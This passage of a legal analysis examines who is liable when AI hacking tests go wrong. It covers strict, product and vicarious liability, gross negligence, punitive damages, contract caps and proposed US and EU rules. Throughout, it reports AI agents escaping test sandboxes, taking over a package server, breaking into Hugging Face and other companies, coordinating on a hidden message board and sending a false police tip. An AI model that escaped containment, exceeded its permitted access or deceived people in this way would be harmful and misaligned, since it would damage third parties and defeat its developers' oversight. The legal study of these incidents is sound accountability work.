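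OpenAI's test is better evidence for strict liability. Its agents escaped twice within two weeks by exploiting different flaws in the same server, the second time after the company had repaired the first flaw. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* mentions Google's disclosure that its Gemini model hacked three companies during testing in May. If the best-funded laboratories all lose control of their tests, then ordinary care is not enough to prevent such failures, unless the whole industry is careless.

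Hugging Face could argue both, because courts let a claimant plead that the defendant was careless and, in the alternative, that no reasonable amount of care would have prevented the harm. OpenAI's best defence to negligence is that its sandbox was reasonable but failed anyway, which would help prove the third factor against it. OpenAI could answer that disconnecting the machines from the internet removes the danger entirely, but if that precaution is reasonable, it will have trouble explaining why it did not take it.

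A California appeal court has applied strict liability to a test before. In *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion* (1967), the company fired a rocket motor fixed to the ground, and neighbours claimed that the vibrations had damaged their water supply. The court treated the firing as ultrahazardous, an older term for abnormally dangerous, and reasoned that a company running such tests for profit should bear the cost instead of its neighbours. Rocket research also had public value, so a useful purpose does not by itself rule out strict liability. Hacking tests differ in that most never affect outsiders, whereas a large rocket motor shakes the ground every time it fires.

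### Two conditions instead of six

Section 20 of the Third Restatement, published in 2010, replaces the six factors with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's value to the community is no longer a separate factor.

The first condition covers victims' care as well as the defendant's. OpenAI could therefore point to the exposed passwords and the flaws in Hugging Face's systems. If most intrusions would fail against careful targets, the remaining risk may not be highly significant. Hugging Face could reply that a model that finds unknown flaws is dangerous to careful targets too.

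Under the second condition, an activity can be in common usage even if few companies carry it on. The Third Restatement gives the example of electricity, which one company may supply to a whole town. Transmitting it is still in common usage because the wires run everywhere and nearly everyone benefits from them. AI developers could make the same argument about AI in general, but it is weak for hacking tests, which a small number of organisations run out of public view.

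Physical harm in the Third Restatement means injury to people or damage to land and tangible property. The Second Restatement similarly covers harm to people, land and movable property. Strict liability therefore removes the need to prove carelessness but does not widen the range of losses a victim can recover. The machine parts wholesaler in the earlier example would still have to persuade a court that its deleted records count as damaged property. If the model had only copied the wholesaler's customer file, strict liability for dangerous activities would probably not help the wholesaler.

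### Weil's argument and Calo's doubt

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, not just hacking tests. His reason is that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably do what their developers intend.

Weil thinks negligence law leaves much of this risk uncovered. A careful developer owes nothing for harm that no known precaution would have prevented, even though it chose to go ahead and the harm fell on third parties. Under strict liability, it would have to count that harm as a cost of the project.

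Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. This matches the sixth factor in the Second Restatement, which California still uses. A claimant could answer that the judge should consider the value of the particular test, not of AI as a whole. For OpenAI's test, the judge would then consider what the public gained from letting hacking agents run behind a server connected to the internet.

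This answer is reasonable, but Calo's prediction may still prove correct. Judges have added few activities to the list of abnormally dangerous ones in recent decades, and many will prefer to leave such a large change to legislators. They can also turn to negligence law, which already gives victims a fairly good case on the published facts. Weil's argument will matter most after an incident in which the developer did everything experts would have recommended.

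### Why an unreleased model is hard to call a product

In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court made manufacturers strictly liable when a product they place on the market has a defect that injures someone. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), it extended this liability to cover injured bystanders. Hugging Face would therefore not need to have bought anything from OpenAI to bring such a claim.

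But OpenAI never put the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack on the market, and no customer had bought it or relied on its safety. A claimant has a better argument if the model is already on sale when the test goes wrong. The developer can still argue that the copy that caused the harm was running in its own test with the filters off, and so differed from the version it sells.

The claimant would also have to show that the model is a product and that it was defective. Courts have traditionally hesitated to call software a product, though this is changing. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim over a released chatbot proceed. A defect is harder to show in a hacking test because the developer wanted a model that could break into computers, so the claimant would have to define the defect as the model's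 failure to stay on its assigned target.

Product liability fits JFrog's package server somewhat better, since JFrog sells the server commercially and it had a flaw. But JFrog could again argue that the server is not meant to contain hacking agents.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend drug and device makers, lists four grounds for suing under it: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. The blog objects that the bill's findings rely on harms alleged in chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided who was liable. A supporter could reply that legislators need not wait for a verdict before acting on a danger.

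The bill's timing rule is a bigger problem for people harmed by a test. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the strict liability ground covers defects present "at the time of deployment". It may not cover a prototype that never leaves the laboratory, unless a court treats running it inside the company as deployment.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, has drafted a product liability bill for state legislatures. The bill would classify the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where a third party has substantially altered the model. This would end the argument about whether software can be a product for those models. A claimant harmed by a prototype would still want explicit wording in the statute that makes the developer liable for harm caused before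 the model is put on the market.

### What Europe changed and what it dropped

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or first go into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, so a company that develops an AI system can be liable as its manufacturer without proof of carelessness. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses or if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove.

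Even if the events of 2026 happened again, these rules would help few of the victims. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, but excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A student might recover compensation if a model deleted their family photographs.

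A manufacturer also has a defence if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting into service means the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A developer that tests a prototype on servers in California could probably rely on this defence. If it ran the same test in a data centre in Ireland, a claimant could argue that the test was a first commercial use, though no court has decided the point.

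The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered businesses as well as individuals. It would still have required fault, but in some cases a court would have presumed that a defendant's breach of duty caused what the AI system did. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, although a research model under test does not clearly belong to that category. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's own law still governs claims based on fault.

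The testing incidents have revived the debate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that several members of the European Parliament worry that people and businesses lack full protection when large companies run harmful experiments. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, has repeatedly said that the EU's AI Act is enough to address the risks from autonomous agents. The Act lets regulators demand information and impose fines, but fines do not pay for a hacked company's repairs.

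French law could offer claimants more than either directive. Under article 1242 of the French Civil Code, people are liable for harm done by things in their custody, meaning things they use, direct and control, even if they were careful. Lawyers disagree about whether software is a "thing" under this article. If it is, a company in Paris could have a strict liability claim for an intrusion without facing California's general bar on claims for pure economic loss.

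It would first have to establish that French law governs. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) identifies uncertain jurisdiction and differing national standards of compensation as major obstacles to claims for cross-border AI harm. Tran also sees the recent European reforms as part of a gradual move towards stricter liability, although the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive shows that this move can stall.

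### If the model were an employee

Under the rule of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Some scholars want courts to apply this rule to companies that use AI agents.

Liability without fault would appeal to a hacked company mainly because the company would not have to prove what OpenAI's staff intended. If a human employee of OpenAI had deliberately broken into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face could sue the employee for trespass to chattels and hold OpenAI responsible for the trespass.

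In California, an employer can be liable even for conduct it has forbidden if that conduct is a foreseeable outgrowth of the work. OpenAI would probably object that the agents were acting outside their job, but they attacked Hugging Face to get a better score on their assigned hacking task. That resembles a salesman lying to meet a target more than one committing a crime unrelated to his work. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would also count as part of the job, because Claude sent it while doing its assigned test. The police would still have to show that the tip was a tort and caused a loss.

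LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* raises a more basic objection. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort, which is a breach of a legal duty. A model has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a tort for which the company would be liable.

There are two ways around this. A court could pretend that a human had done what the model did and ask whether that person would have been liable. This needs little new law, but LawAI warns that it may lead courts to overlook important differences between people and AI systems. For example, it is unclear what a reasonable person would do in the position of one of 1,200 agents sharing a message board. The second way, which LawAI prefers, is for the law to give AI agents duties of their own and make the company pay when its agent breaches one. A legislature could impose these duties without giving models rights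 or property, which should ease any fear that this is a first step towards treating them as legal persons.

Either version would not settle which company is the employer when a partner runs the test, as Irregular did for Anthropic. Courts already face this problem when one business lends a worker to another, and they look mainly at who controlled the work. They sometimes hold both businesses liable, which would suit Anthropic's tests reasonably well.

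### Three proposals to widen liability

The break-ins have made liability popular with politicians of both parties. The Trump administration has embraced it as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Other legislators want to narrow developers' liability.

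Three broader proposals differ in whom they cover and how much harm a victim must suffer before liability applies. None is law, and two are discussion drafts, which members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

| | Catastrophic harm model bill | CLAIM Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and date | Future of Life Institute, July 2026, as a template for states | Rep. Lori Trahan, draft of 7 October 2026 | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, draft of 2 December 2026 |
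| Who would be liable | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Developers whose AI agents cause harm | Developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones |
| Standard | Strict liability, but only for catastrophic harm | An easier route to damages for third parties | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| Are tests covered? | Probably | Probably, if the developer's own test agents count | Probably |

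The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out the first proposal, which is separate from the institute's product liability bill. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers would be strictly liable if such a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm can come from one event or build up over any 12-month period.

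Victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not argue that the model acted on its own. The institute's summary describes the dangerous activity as developing frontier AI, which would include testing it. But it also refers to companies that "develop and release" these systems, so a defendant could argue that the law doesn't cover an unreleased prototype. Legislators who want the law to cover tests should therefore state this explicitly.

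None of the known incidents of 2026 came close to these thresholds, except perhaps if a court took a generous view of what disrupts critical infrastructure. If only the wholesaler's $120,000 repair bill counted as property damage, it would take more than 8,000 similar break-ins within 12 months to reach $1 billion:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ $120,000 ≈ 8,333

The high threshold addresses the objection that strict liability would burden ordinary software companies, but it leaves victims of smaller break-ins to rely on existing law, which the bill preserves. The limit of 10²⁶ operations could also exclude some dangerous models, because developers may find ways to train them with less computing power.

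Another objection is that negligence law already covers careless developers, so strict liability would only add a penalty for careful ones. The Future of Life Institute replies that victims cannot prove carelessness when a few companies hold the evidence, and that the risk remains high even with safeguards. The point about evidence is weaker when a developer publishes a detailed account, as OpenAI did.

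The bill would also void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. It places liability only on frontier developers, so it would normally not cover a specialist such as Irregular. If a catastrophe occurred during a partner's test, the developer could therefore be strictly liable even if the partner had caused it by misconfiguring a machine. The institute would presumably answer that the developer chose the partner and could have checked the machine.

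Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act targets more ordinary harm. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that they could seek damages. Its effect would depend on which obstacle the final text removes. Hugging Face can probably already show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, so a statutory duty would add little. A right to recover the cost of investigating copied files would help Hugging Face much more.

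The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act most closely fits the events of 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Act's liability rules would make developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An escape from a sandbox is that kind of action. When Congresswoman Sara Jacobs presented the Act's outline in November, she complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" and hack other companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

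A statute could make a developer liable for unintended actions without making that liability strict. It could remove the need to prove intent, which is the main weakness of a federal hacking claim, and still let the developer defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. For small and medium-sized harms, the SAFE AI Act would be stricter than the Future of Life Institute's bill if it allows no such defence.

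The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. If a model escaped during an evaluator's test, the developer might be liable for a test it had not designed, while the government might be immune from suit. It would be fair to hold the developer responsible for the servers and network, since it would still control them, but harder to justify making it pay for harm caused by the evaluator's instructions.

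Hashim and colleagues consider delay the bill's biggest problem, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, third parties harmed by a test would depend mainly on state law. The sponsors intend the bill as a minimum standard, so California or another state could adopt a stricter rule sooner.

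## What is gross negligence, and which contract limits does it undo?

A careless developer owes a hacked company the same compensation however serious the mistake was. The degree of fault matters when the company seeks punitive damages, when the developer claims on its insurance, or when a testing partner relies on a contract that limits its liability. Lawyers grade fault from ordinary negligence to willful misconduct, but these terms mean different things in California, New York, Delaware and England.

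### From carelessness to intent

| Degree of fault | Meaning | Example in a hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Failure to take reasonable care | An engineer checks the sandbox but overlooks one open connection |
| Gross negligence (California) | Lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from ordinary care | Nobody checks the sandbox before hundreds of runs |
| Recklessness | Going ahead despite a known, or obvious, serious risk that could have been reduced at small cost | A manager learns that the machine is online and starts the test anyway to save an hour |
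| Willful misconduct | Intentional wrongdoing, done knowing that harm is probable | A manager sees the model inside a stranger's server and lets it continue |

In California, a company can be grossly negligent without noticing the danger, because the test compares its conduct with ordinary care. A company is reckless only if it knew of the danger or the danger was too obvious to miss. Willful misconduct usually involves deliberate wrongdoing, but California courts also use the term for a defendant who should have known that injury was probable and consciously did nothing to prevent it.

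The California Supreme Court set out the state's definition of gross negligence in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007). Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with epilepsy and developmental disabilities, drowned at a city summer camp. Her mother had warned the city that Katie was prone to seizures in water, and had signed a form releasing the city from liability for negligence. The city assigned a counsellor to watch Katie at the pool. On the day she drowned, Katie had a mild seizure. The counsellor watched her for about 45 minutes, decided that she could swim, and later looked away for no more than 15 seconds.

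The court defined gross negligence as either a "want of even scant care" or conduct that falls extremely far short of ordinary care. It described recklessness separately, as intentionally doing something so dangerous that the person knows or should know that harm is highly probable. The court let the parents' suit go ahead because the release could not cover gross negligence. A release that did cover it would free the city from even a minimal standard of care.

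New York sets a higher bar for gross negligence when a contract limits liability. *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp* (Kaye, 1992) concerned a company that monitored a skyscraper's fire alarms. An engineer phoned to ask the company to switch the alarm service back on. The dispatcher thought he wanted it switched off, and ignored the fire signals that arrived minutes later. The building's owner sued several companies for more than $7 million. The monitoring contract excluded liability for negligence and, if that exclusion failed, limited damages to $250 or less. Kaye held that the exclusion would not protect the company if it had been grossly negligent, and left it to a trial to decide whether it had been.

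In *Colnaghi, USA, Ltd. v. Jewelers Prot. Servs., Ltd* (1993), burglars entered an art gallery through a skylight that the alarm company had left unprotected and stole 20 paintings. The gallery's expert called the alarm system "far below professional standards and customary practice in the industry". In California, that evidence might have persuaded a jury of an extreme departure from ordinary care. The New York Court of Appeals dismissed the claim without a trial. It held that gross negligence in this setting "differs in kind, not only degree" from ordinary negligence, and requires reckless disregard for others' rights or conduct that "smacks" of intentional wrongdoing.

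Delaware law matters because many technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated there. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Jardel v. Hughes* (1987) that gross negligence "signifies more than ordinary inadvertence or inattention" but is still a degree of negligence. In disputes over how directors and managers run a company, Delaware judges require more, usually "reckless indifference" or actions outside the bounds of reason. If the parties to a contract choose Delaware law but don't define gross negligence, they can argue for either meaning.

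English tort law has no separate category of gross negligence. In 1843 a judge, Baron Rolfe, dismissed the phrase as ordinary negligence with "a vituperative epithet" added. Commercial contracts still use the phrase, so courts have to interpret it. In *Red Sea Tankers v. Papachristidis* (1997), Mr Justice Mance held that it could include "serious disregard of or indifference to an obvious risk", even if the defendant did not appreciate the risk.

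### Was the restart on 7 July gross negligence?

OpenAI is most exposed to a claim of gross negligence for restarting hacking tests two days after it discovered that agents had taken over its package server. A claimant would have to show that the restart was an extreme departure from ordinary care, not just a mistake. The best argument is that responders had found an unauthorised administrator account and plugins that let agents run commands on the server, yet OpenAI did not take the obvious precaution of disconnecting the rebuilt server during the tests.

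OpenAI can answer that its repairs of 5 and 6 July amounted to far more than scant care. Its quick response shows that it did not ignore the danger, though it may have misjudged how much remained.

Two California appeal decisions about gyms show how a court might choose between these arguments. Both are cited in Justia's *CACI No. 425. "Gross Negligence" Explained*, a page on the state's standard jury instruction. In *Grebing v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2015), part of an exercise machine failed and injured a member. The gym employed a technician to inspect its equipment daily, and the court found no gross negligence. In *Jimenez v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2015), a woman fell backwards off a treadmill and hit her head on a machine less than four feet behind it. The treadmill's manufacturer recommended six feet of clear space, and the court held that a jury should decide whether the gym was grossly negligent.

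OpenAI would compare its repairs to the inspections in *Grebing*. The claimant would want evidence like the manufacturer's manual in *Jimenez*, such as an internal policy or an engineer's message advising that the server stay offline. Discussions at OpenAI between 5 and 7 July could therefore decide the issue. If a security team examined the rebuilt server and reported it was safe, the restart looks like an ordinary mistake. If a manager overruled a recommendation to wait, a jury could find gross negligence and perhaps recklessness.

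Recklessness is harder to establish on the published facts. In cases about emergency drivers, the New York Court of Appeals has required that the driver disregard "a known or obvious risk" that made harm highly probable, and do so with conscious indifference to the outcome. Repairing the server and notifying the vendor do not look like indifference. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the wider implications of the agents' message board and internet access "were not yet understood" at the time. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect.

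Failing to understand a danger is not a complete defence if the danger was obvious. But the serious damage that responders had found by 5 July was inside OpenAI's own network, so OpenAI can argue that its staff foresaw more internal damage, not an attack on an outsider. The claimant would reply that an OpenAI team had already seen agents reach the internet in late May, so the next escape might not stay inside the company.

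The nonprofit LASST takes a much harsher view, alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of rogue agents were operating without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. But Bot Mutiny notes that much of the complaint draws on the public reports by OpenAI and METR. Those reports contain more about what the agents did than about what managers knew.

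The earlier decision to let a run continue on 27 June would be especially difficult to call gross negligence under New York law. In *Consumers Distributing Co. v. Baker* (1994), a New York Appellate Division case, a security company's employee twice failed to respond to a signal of a possible burglary, despite hourly audible reminders. The court considered this clearly negligent but not grossly negligent. OpenAI's responders at least investigated their alert before deciding the run could continue.

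The choice of law could affect whether Anthropic's open internet connection counts as gross negligence. A California jury could find that Anthropic failed to take even scant care because it didn't check the one condition on which the evaluation's safety depended. Under New York's standard, Anthropic's honest belief that the machines were offline would be a strong defence, since a company rarely shows reckless disregard for a danger it believes it has removed. Its reliance on a specialist contractor would help its defence in both states.

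### Whose knowledge counts as the company's?

A company is responsible for gross negligence by employees doing their jobs, even if no executive knew about it. Recklessness and willful misconduct are harder to attribute to a company because they depend on knowledge, which in a large company is spread among many people. At OpenAI, the team that noticed forbidden internet access in May, the responders of 27 June and the leaders who handled the July takeover may each have known only part of what happened.

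Federal courts have disagreed about whether a claimant can combine what different employees knew to show what their company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury do this when deciding whether a bank had knowingly failed to report large cash withdrawals. In *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), another appeals court refused to let the government combine several employees' innocent knowledge to prove that a contractor knowingly made false claims. Neither decision binds a California court in a negligence case.

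Combining the fragments can show that OpenAI had the relevant facts, but it is harder to show that anyone consciously disregarded them, because no single person may have seen how dangerous they were together. A claimant would therefore look for one manager who knew about both the earlier internet access and the server takeover and approved the restart.

### When punitive damages become possible

Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows punitive damages for a tort if the claimant proves "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. Gross negligence is not enough. Malice includes conduct intended to injure and despicable conduct that shows a willful and conscious disregard for the rights or safety of others.

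On the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His statement would make it awkward for Hugging Face to claim that OpenAI meant to injure it. It does not rule out conscious disregard, however, and he made it a month before OpenAI published its detailed account of the warnings.

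The statute also requires that an officer, director or managing agent of the company committed, authorised or approved the malicious conduct, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees who exercise substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy, and held that a supervisor who ran eight shops qualified. An on-call engineer at OpenAI probably would not qualify, but the head of a research or security department might.

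OpenAI's statement that its leaders did not understand the significance of the message board is therefore more useful against punitive damages than against ordinary negligence. To overcome it, a claimant needs evidence about those leaders. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford's crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable, and senior managers went ahead without inexpensive improvements. OpenAI's tests also revealed a danger, but the company tried to correct it. The cases would be much more similar if documents showed that OpenAI's executives had rejected an inexpensive safeguard.

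The US Constitution restricts the amount. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be lawful. If the machine parts wholesaler in the earlier example suffered $390,000 in recoverable losses, a ratio of nine to one would give:

$390,000 × 9 = $3,510,000

Courts often approve much less. A business partner who sues only for breach of contract cannot get punitive damages under section 3294, even if the breach was deliberate.

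### A worse finding can leave less money

A defendant found to have committed willful misconduct can lose its insurance coverage. Under section 533 of California's Insurance Code, an insurer does not have to pay for a loss caused by the insured's "wilful act", but it is still liable for one caused by the insured's negligence. For a wilful act, courts generally require more than recklessness, such as an intention to cause damage or an act that the insured knows is highly likely to cause it. Gross negligence is therefore normally insurable unless the policy excludes it.

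In *PPG Industries v. Transamerica Insurance* (1999), the California Supreme Court refused to let a company shift a punitive damages award to its insurer, partly because the award would no longer punish the company.

A victim who proves worse conduct may recover less money. Suppose that a small testing partner has $2 million in assets and a $10 million insurance policy, and that its test caused $8 million in damage. If the victim proves negligence, the policy can cover the whole loss. If the victim proves that the partner's owners knowingly let the model attack, the insurer can refuse to pay, and the victim may have to pursue the partner's $2 million. The victim's lawyers may therefore prefer to prove carelessness and not allege that the owners knew. They would have less reason to leave out that allegation against OpenAI, which could pay the $8 million itself.

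### How contracts divide the loss

A developer running a test may have contracts with a testing partner, a cloud host and customers. A damage cap limits how much one party can owe another. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses, often when an outsider sues. A carve-out removes the cap, or the duty to indemnify, for specified conduct such as gross negligence.

OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 limited each side's total liability to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, with exceptions for gross negligence, willful misconduct and indemnities. A business that had spent $60,000 on OpenAI's services in that period could usually recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI for an ordinary mistake. The standard agreement of Amazon Web Services, a cloud host, has a similar twelve-month limit. It also requires customers to cover claims that outsiders bring against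 Amazon over the customers' use of the service, so a developer that tests on rented servers may have to pay the host's legal bills as well as its own.

The contract between Anthropic and Irregular is not public. A specialist tester has good reason to insist on a cap on its liability, because a single escape could cost far more than the tester earns from a contract. Without exceptions to that cap, the developer could be left paying for the tester's worst mistakes, so it has good reason to insist on them.

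The exact term used in a carve-out is worth negotiating. Kearns (2014), in *Just what is "Gross Negligence"?*, describes how lawyers for property managers usually ask that managers lose the owner's indemnity only for gross negligence, not for an ordinary mistake. He warns that the term makes a real difference in New York and Delaware. His follow-up, *"Gross negligence" revisited* (Kearns, 2020), adds that businesses care a great deal about defeating such a claim before trial, because trials are expensive and unpredictable. New York's demanding test makes early dismissal easier, as it did for the alarm company in the art gallery case. California usually treats gross negligence as a question of fact, so more disputes there reach a jury.

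These contracts do not bind anyone who did not agree to them. In *Liability and Insurance Comments*, Weil and Arnold (2025) favour giving developers, users and intermediaries wide freedom to waive liability or divide it among themselves. They make an exception for harm to third parties, who have no contract through which to negotiate a price for the risk.

An outsider must still prove its own claim. Two of the paintings stolen through the unprotected skylight belonged to Umberto Melina, who had left them with the gallery to sell. He had no contract with the alarm company, so its exclusion clause did not bind him. A New York appeal court still dismissed his claim, because the company owed him no duty of care. The owner of a hacked server is in a better position, because the developer's test created the danger, while the alarm company had only failed to protect against burglars.

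If an evaluation harms a platform that does business with the developer, the contract between them may affect the developer's liability. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so a court would have to decide whether their terms cover an attack unrelated to OpenAI's ordinary use of the service. Platforms write such terms mainly to limit their own liability, so the terms are less likely to protect a customer who breaks in.

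### When the law overrides a limit

Under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, a contract cannot exempt someone from responsibility for their own fraud, for "willful injury to the person or property of another", or for a violation of law. The section, which dates from 1872, does not mention damage caps, so companies could argue that a cap was valid even for deliberate harm because it reduced their responsibility without removing it.

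The California Supreme Court rejected this argument in a dispute about barbecue sauce. New England Country Foods alleged that VanLaw Food Products, which it had hired to manufacture its sauce, copied the recipe near the end of their three-year contract and tried to sell the sauce directly to the grocery chain Trader Joe's. New England Country Foods claimed $6 million, but the contract limited the kinds of damages either side could recover (Nair, *California Supreme Court Strikes Willful Injury Limitation in BBQ Sauce Manufacturing Dispute*). A unanimous court held that section 1668 invalidates limits on damages for willful injury as well as complete exemptions from liability for it (Liu 2025, *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc*).

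The decision still lets companies cap damages for a deliberate breach of contract, as the law firm Pillsbury points out. If a testing partner chooses to skip a promised monthly report because it is too busy, the breach is willful, but the cap applies. But if the partner deliberately lets a model wreck another company's server, section 1668 overrides the cap.

Section 1668 also refers to violations of law "whether willful or negligent". A partner that knowingly let a model enter someone's computer could violate California's hacking statute, which would give the developer a second argument against the cap. A merely careless partner probably would not have violated it, because the statute's main offences require knowledge.

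Ordinary negligence rarely defeats a liability cap in a contract between two businesses. In *Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems* (2012), a California appeal court enforced a clause limiting a laboratory's liability to a company that was unhappy with the laboratory's testing of its food disinfection equipment. California courts are stricter when a service is essential to the public and customers have no real power to negotiate. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital's release from liability for negligence towards a patient. A contract between an AI developer and a specialist tester is unlikely to receive this stricter treatment.

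California law is less clear on whether gross negligence defeats a liability cap in a business contract that has no carve-out for it. The Santa Barbara decision concerned recreation and a clause that left the victim with nothing, though some lower courts have applied its reasoning outside recreation. A negotiated cap of several million dollars is easier to defend than a complete release because it still gives the partner a substantial reason to be careful.

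New York has a clearer rule for breach of contract. In *Matter of Part 60 Put-Back Litig*, a dispute over mortgage-backed securities, Fahey (2020) held that gross negligence defeats only clauses that exclude liability altogether or reduce damages to a nominal sum, such as the $250 in the fire alarm case, and not reasonable limits on recovery. A New York developer that wants to recover more than a reasonable cap when its partner is grossly negligent therefore has to write that exception into the contract.

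Delaware courts generally enforce liability limits that experienced businesses agree to, but in *Abry Partners v. F&W Acquisition* (2006) a judge refused to let a seller use such a limit to protect itself from liability for its own deliberate lies. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many limits on liability for negligence to be reasonable, and forbids any limit on liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. The Act does not distinguish between ordinary and gross negligence.

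### A $40 million judgment under a $5 million cap

Suppose a testing partner tells a developer, without checking, that a machine is offline. The machine is online, and a model running on it breaks into a shipping company's systems and destroys them. The shipping company, which has no contract with either business, sues the developer and wins $40 million in compensation.

The partner promised to indemnify the developer for outsiders' claims that result from the partner's mistakes. The contract caps the partner's liability, including the indemnity, at $5 million, but removes the cap for gross negligence and willful misconduct. For simplicity, the example assumes that the indemnity covers the entire claim. In every case below, the developer pays the shipping company $40 million.

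| Partner's conduct | Partner repays the developer | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $5 million | $35 million |
| Gross negligence, and the partner can pay in full | $40 million | Nothing |
| Gross negligence, but the partner has only $12 million, including insurance | $12 million | $28 million |
| Gross negligence, in a New York contract without the carve-out | $5 million | $35 million |

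A finding of gross negligence can be worth up to $35 million to the developer, so the developer and its partner may well end up in a second lawsuit after the shipping company has been paid. That would be awkward for the developer, which would have to argue that its partner ran the test with hardly any care after probably arguing in the first case that the test was reasonably safe.

The governing law could decide the second case. A California jury might find that reporting a machine offline without checking was an extreme departure from ordinary care. A New York judge might compare the mistake to the unprotected skylight and find no recklessness, which would leave the cap in place even with the carve-out. But if the partner knew that nobody had checked, it made a promise about safety without any basis, which is much closer to recklessness.

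The developer may share the blame because it could have checked the connection itself. California courts usually require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's active negligence. If the indemnity covers only the partner's share, and the developer was 20% at fault, the most the developer can recover falls to:

$40 million × 80% = $32 million

The developer would then bear at least $8 million even if its partner was grossly negligent and could pay in full.

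The cap protects the partner only against the developer. If the shipping company sues the partner instead, it can claim the whole $40 million, because California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses. The partner could seek the developer's 20% share, or $8 million, but would have to bear the other $32 million, even though its contract caps its liability at $5 million. A careful tester therefore also asks the developer to cover any claims by outsiders above the cap. The developer will usually agree only if that promise has the same carve-out for gross negligence, so a tester that a court found grossly negligent would lose this protection too.

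## Which laws and bills would shield developers, and what do they except?

A statute, unlike a contract, can take away a third party's right to sue. Two American bills would protect AI developers from some lawsuits. In December 2026, the White House also told federal agencies to look for ways to ease liability for companies that report cyber incidents. Liability shields differ in whom they protect, which claims they block, what the protected company must do in return, which conduct they except, and who must prove that an exception applies.

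### Two bills that would block lawsuits

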